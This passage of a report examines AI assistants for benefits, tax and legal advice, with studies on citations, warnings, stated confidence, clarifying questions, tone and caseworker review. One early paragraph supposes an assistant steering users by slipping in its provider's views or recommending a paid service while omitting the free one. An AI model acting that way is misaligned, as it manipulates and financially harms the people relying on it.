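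People who use a general-purpose assistant have less control. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of AI services' terms, found that even a promise of notice before changes doesn't help much when the terms contain so little about features and quality. Users, who probably haven't read the terms, have to rely on the provider to keep the service as good as it was. Someone who has let an assistant handle their benefit renewals for five years can't easily tell whether its answers have got worse, and may have forgotten how to do the renewals without it.

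A company that controls the answers could also try to influence what people believe, for example by slipping its own views on taxes or benefits into ordinary replies. But it has simpler ways to steer people than persuasion.

Intuit hid its free tax-filing page from search engines rather than arguing against free filing. An assistant could likewise recommend a paid service without mentioning the free one, and a user who had never heard of the free one wouldn't know to object.

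### Questions people would rather keep private

What a client tells a solicitor to get legal advice is generally privileged, meaning an opponent can't demand to see it. Chatbot conversations have no such settled protection, and American courts disagree about when to shield them. Deleting a conversation may not erase it. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, even though the people who wrote them had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The order stayed in force until that September.

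This affects the quality of the advice as well as privacy, because the embarrassing fact is often the decisive one. A tenant may have an unauthorised lodger, or a claimant may have earned some cash and not reported it. If they leave that out, the assistant's advice will not fit their situation.

People have to sign in to the GOV.UK app through One Login, the government's identity service, before they can use GOV.UK Chat, the government's chatbot. A claimant with unreported earnings may therefore be afraid to ask it how to put things right, even if nobody at the benefits office would ever see the question. They could read the same guidance on the website without giving a name.

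### The phone line and the people who need it

The British government hopes that GOV.UK Chat will relieve its call centres, some of which take around 100,000 calls a day, and free their staff for complex cases. That would help people with such cases, as long as the call centres keep those staff.

A government that halves its call centre staff because a chatbot has halved the calls could leave too few people to answer the rest. Suppose a centre gets 50 simple calls that take 5 minutes each and 50 hard ones that take 20, for a total of 1,250 minutes. If a chatbot answers all the simple questions, the hard calls still take 1,000 minutes, so the work falls by only a fifth. Half the staff would have only 625 minutes for those calls, and the people left waiting would be those the chatbot couldn't help.

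Many of them would also be unable to use the chatbot. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the tool is in the GOV.UK app, which excludes anyone without a smartphone or tablet. Others have a device but would struggle to type a question or follow the answer. In the OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, about 18% of adults in England aged 16 to 65 scored at or below the lowest level of literacy. A voice assistant could help some of them more than a leaflet does, but they would still have to check its answer against pages they find hard to read.

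JUSTICE found that 26% of 18- to 24-year-olds with a recent legal problem had used a chatbot for it, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. Users were also more likely to be male and employed. The researchers recruited respondents through an online panel, so they missed people who are offline, and the real gap is probably wider. They conclude that the technology may be widening the justice gap for women, older people and the unemployed.

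These differences would matter less if people could still do without an assistant as easily as they can now. Hoffman expects that when courts judge what a reasonable person would have understood, they will start to assume that consumers had AI help. A pensioner who signed a contract without that help could then lose a case that they would win today on the same wording.

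## Which designs leave people able to check and to act for themselves?

GOV.UK Chat leaves much of the checking to its users. Before their first question, they see three short screens about what the chatbot covers, the possibility of AI mistakes and how the chatbot uses conversation data. Every answer links to the official guidance. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which built it, wants people to know about the "small, unavoidable risk" of a wrong answer and to have an easy way to check.

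Other designs quote the source, make people think before they see an answer, or have a trained adviser read the answer first. Most tests of these designs involved students, paid survey-takers or caseworkers, and someone worried about losing a benefit may react differently.

### Links and quotations

A link to a source helps people check an answer only if they open it. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to use nine AI assistants and judge whether the answers were accurate. Even with that instruction, the students largely ignored the sources. ChatGPT's sources got the most attention, with a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction ratings were still mostly above 4 out of 5.

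That study had only twelve students, but a larger experiment found something similar. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded which web pages 199 people visited while a chatbot helped them with general-knowledge questions. Many people checked its answers, but only about 1% of the ordinary pages they visited came from the chatbot's links. A button beside the chatbot opened a Google search, and people who wanted to check seem to have preferred searching for themselves.

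Links can also reassure people who never open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with no citations, one citation or five. People trusted the answers more when there were citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though this may be partly because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check.

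In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, the computer scientist Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that adding an explanation made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, while adding sources made them rely less on wrong answers.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, cite this work as a reason for the design of their tool, which helps courts check debt cases that the defendant never answered. The tool finds and verifies the relevant passages in the case file before writing a recommendation from them. It highlights each quotation in the original document so a reviewer can see it in context.

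In a test with 66 law students, those with the tool were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate than those without it. Errors fell by up to 62% on requirements that took a lot of searching. But the experiment compared the whole tool with no tool, so the recommendations may have helped more than the quotations. Law students also know what to look for in a quoted passage, but a debtor may not.

Gosciak and colleagues suggested adding word-for-word quotations to benefits chatbots after caseworkers in their study failed to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. They announced a follow-up study on whether citations make caseworkers more accurate, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

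### Warnings and stated confidence

A general warning applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it can't help people tell them apart. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a warning makes people reject some of its answers at random, they will reject, on average, nine right answers for every wrong one.

People may also ignore the warning. Jo and colleagues gave ten food-assistance applicants an assistant with explicit disclaimers, and the interviewers also stressed the risk of errors. Five of the ten still accepted its answers without checking.

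*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three designs on 400 American crowdworkers, who answered logic questions from the law-school entrance test and estimated quantities with advice from a language model. One group saw a disclaimer with the advice, another saw the uncertain parts highlighted, and a third saw the reasoning without the final answer. The designs reduced over-reliance but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to follow the advice.

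Gosciak and colleagues worry that a warning could make benefits caseworkers reject more correct suggestions. The caseworkers in their study already rejected many of these.

Stated confidence has more potential because it can vary from one answer to the next. In an earlier experiment, Kim and colleagues had a model begin some answers to medical questions with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". People agreed with those answers less often and got more questions right. But Yazan and colleagues report that people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

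Confidence scores work only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. They also help more if users and models make different mistakes. Many people in British Columbia, for example, wrongly believe that private car sales are always final. If an assistant confidently makes the same mistake, a high confidence score will strengthen their belief.

It is more useful to tell people exactly what is uncertain. In Vals AI's sample conversation about Missouri, the assistant couldn't find out which of two rules the state used to remove unused food benefits. It wrote out the question for the client to ask the benefits office, and explained that staff on the card helpline usually couldn't answer it.

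### Thinking before seeing the answer

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment that predates ChatGPT, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to slow people down before they accepted an AI's advice. They asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to choose an ingredient before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to click to see it. The researchers call these designs "cognitive forcing" because they interrupt the habit of accepting whatever appears on the screen.

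People who used these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw the advice and an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy thinking hard gained the most. A benefits office chatbot built this way could help those people and annoy everyone else. GOV.UK Chat's users were happier with faster answers, so its designers have little reason to add a delay.

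The closest test with language models is in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, which included a version that showed the reasoning but left out the answer. People had to work out the conclusion themselves, but this didn't solve the problem of when to trust the model either.

Thinking harder helps less with official rules than with meals if people know something about food but not the rules. A pensioner who has never heard of the £35,000 limit, for example, gains little from guessing whether they must repay a heating payment. It would make more sense to have them write down all their income first, since they know that.

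### Asking for the missing fact

A chatbot can get the missing fact by asking for it, as HMRC's online checker does. Even weak models gained from this in Vals AI's tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 met 15% of the criteria when it gave a single reply without searching, and 54% when it could search and hold a conversation. But another model played the client in those tests, and real people may misunderstand the question or not know the answer.

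Choosing what to ask is also hard. *Receiver-Conditioned Clarification for Multi-Agent Food Assistance* (2026) tested a method for choosing questions on HoosierHelp, a benchmark for finding food assistance. The system identified the right resource 72.1% of the time but completed the whole task only 57.8% of the time. That completion rate was 3.7 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. The system also processed about 5% less text, so the improvement didn't come from longer conversations.

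People might also learn something from a good question. A pensioner who is asked about savings interest learns that interest matters, and may remember this when their savings grow. That would be a small step towards a working understanding of the rules, though nobody seems to have tested whether people remember such questions.

GOV.UK Chat already asks users to clarify ambiguous questions, but LITRG's question about a pension of £33,000 was clear and only left out any other income. In such cases, the chatbot could give a conditional answer, such as "No, unless your total income is over £35,000". This adds one clause, avoids another round of questions, and puts the condition in the first sentence, where people are most likely to read it.

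### A friendlier chatbot

In *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits*, Code for America, a nonprofit that helps governments improve their services, recommends "warm, direct phrasing" for benefits chatbots. This is good advice because some of the applicants whom Jo and colleagues interviewed had met hostile or suspicious caseworkers, who made them feel like criminals. One applicant liked being able to ask a chatbot questions all day without bothering anyone.

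But warmth may make wrong answers more persuasive. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot gave each person three right and three wrong answers. It was neutral with one group, but with the other it opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further.

The friendly style didn't affect whether people checked. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none, which suggests that checking depends mostly on people's existing habits. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check other sources.

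When the chatbot was wrong, though, people using the friendly version were more likely to choose its answer. Their odds were about twice as high, but the margin of error runs from almost no difference to nearly four times. The share of right answers didn't fall significantly, so some of these people might otherwise have picked a different wrong answer. Participants rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, so comparing the friendly version with a colder one might have shown a bigger difference.

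Checking didn't always help, either. People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, possibly because the researchers had chosen questions on which websites disagree. People who tended to consult a second AI did better, but each person did no better on the questions where they consulted it more. Those who consulted it often may already have been better at this kind of task.

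A chatbot could express sympathy to someone who has lost a benefit and still explain the rule in neutral terms. This seems a sensible compromise, but it needs testing.

### A trained person in between

Another option is to give the assistant to a caseworker, who can ask the client for missing facts and explain the answer. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, describe a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot that included 61 caseworkers from six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used it. They sent an average of 14 questions each, about one a week, and use declined over time.

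According to the summary, the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%. This figure appears to come from the experiment with 125 caseworkers, not from the pilot. In that experiment, caseworkers scored 49% alone and an average of 70.4% with suggestions. That is a gain of about 21 percentage points, or 44% of the original score, so the 40% is probably a relative figure too. The researchers also set the accuracy of the suggestions, so the result doesn't show how much the real chatbot helped clients.

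The pilot's own results were weaker. There were signs that the chatbot reduced learning and psychological costs for caseworkers, but they weren't statistically significant.

Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives several reasons why caseworkers stopped using the chatbot or used it little. Some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the tool existed. Others already knew the answer or preferred the official websites, which is consistent with the aim of avoiding dependence. The chatbot also lacked local information, such as nearby shelters. Some caseworkers feared passing on outdated rules and wanted a "last updated" date on every answer. A date would be easy to add, and lay users could understand it without knowing the rules.

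Caseworkers can also simplify the text for clients. Nava's *Assistive Chatbot* describes a tool that pairs each answer with direct quotations so that caseworkers can verify it. The chatbot's answers required the reading ability of a 15- to 18-year-old, above the recommended level of about 13 or 14, and the policy manuals required college-level reading. Many clients would struggle to use the quotations without help.

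Citizens Advice, a British network of charities that gives free advice, requires a supervisor to review every answer its AI assistant, Caddy, drafts for advisers. According to Stanford Law School, the charity also requires that clients always speak to a human, that Caddy use only approved sources, and that advisers know when information comes from AI. Citizens Advice tested Caddy in six local offices for four to six weeks.

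In an early trial, 80% of Caddy's answers were good enough to pass on unchanged. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that the results came from more than 1,000 calls and that the tool seemed to make advisers more confident. But confident advisers may still miss errors, and caseworkers in Los Angeles stopped few of the wrong suggestions they saw. A proper test would add some wrong answers to Caddy's drafts and count how many the supervisors caught.

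A supervisor who has to correct one in five of Caddy's answers has good reason to keep reading closely. If Caddy improves until only one in 50 needs correcting, the same supervisor may start approving answers with little thought. Reviewing every answer also takes up the time of the most experienced staff, whom clients with difficult cases need most.

Similar tools are now reaching government offices. In May 2026, Code for America (2026) announced that it was working with Anthropic on Claude-based tools for caseworkers who administer SNAP. If a caseworker misses a tool's error, it could affect the decision on someone's benefits, not just the advice they get.

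### The cost of checking

For lay people, checking an assistant's answer can be as much trouble as the problem it was meant to solve. Jo and colleagues treat this checking as a compliance cost. One applicant liked the chatbot because it avoided an hour on hold, but would then have looked for the official website and called the SNAP office "just to double-check". Another wanted the chatbot to show where in the regulations an answer came from, which would make checking quicker for people who can follow regulations.

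Some chatbot users may not realise that they still have to apply. Code for America reports that nearly half of the people who used Wanda, a chatbot for a New York nutrition programme, thought they were starting an application. An answer about eligibility could leave such a person waiting for a decision on an application they never submitted.

A tool built around one problem can make the next step much clearer. Guarino's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes one for Californians whose food benefits hadn't arrived because of a problem with a regular report. In one month, it helped about 1,300 people try to get their benefits back without reapplying, though that figure doesn't measure how many succeeded.

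People soon find out whether advice like this worked, because the money either arrives or doesn't. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, paying people and giving them quick feedback made them better at rejecting wrong answers.

### One answer, rewritten

GOV.UK Chat's answer to the pensioner with £33,000 began with "No" and mentioned the income threshold further down. A version that helps the pensioner act alone might read:

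> You only have to repay your winter fuel payment if your total income for the tax year is over £35,000. That includes your pensions, savings interest, dividends and any other taxable income, but not your partner's income. With a pension of £33,000, you would have to repay the full amount if your other taxable income came to more than £2,000. If HMRC tries to take the money back and your total is £35,000 or less, you can tell them which figure is wrong. If you disagree with a formal decision, you can usually appeal to HMRC within 30 days, and the decision letter should explain how.

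The relevant sentence from the guidance would appear under the answer, with a link and the date of the last update. The answer leaves out the exemption for people on pension credit, because someone with a pension this large is very unlikely to get that credit.

| Part of the answer | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| Condition in the first sentence | Indirect: homeowners often misread policies that put exclusions later |
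| Action: add up total income | Partial: asking for facts improved answers to simulated clients |
| Reason: HMRC looks at the total | Mixed: explanations can also make people rely on wrong answers |
| Fact that would change the result: £2,000 of other income | None yet with lay people and official rules |
| Where to object or appeal | None yet |
| Quotation and link | Mixed: sources reduced reliance on wrong answers in one experiment, but people rarely open links |
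| Neutral tone | Limited: one experiment with general-knowledge questions |

The £2,000 figure and the route to an appeal have the least evidence behind them, although they do the most to make the pensioner independent. The pensioner could use them to deal with new savings interest or a mistake by HMRC without asking the chatbot again.

The rewritten answer is well over a hundred words, and many people won't finish it. Someone who stops after the first sentence will still have seen the £35,000 limit, whereas the original answer began with "No" and gave the limit later.
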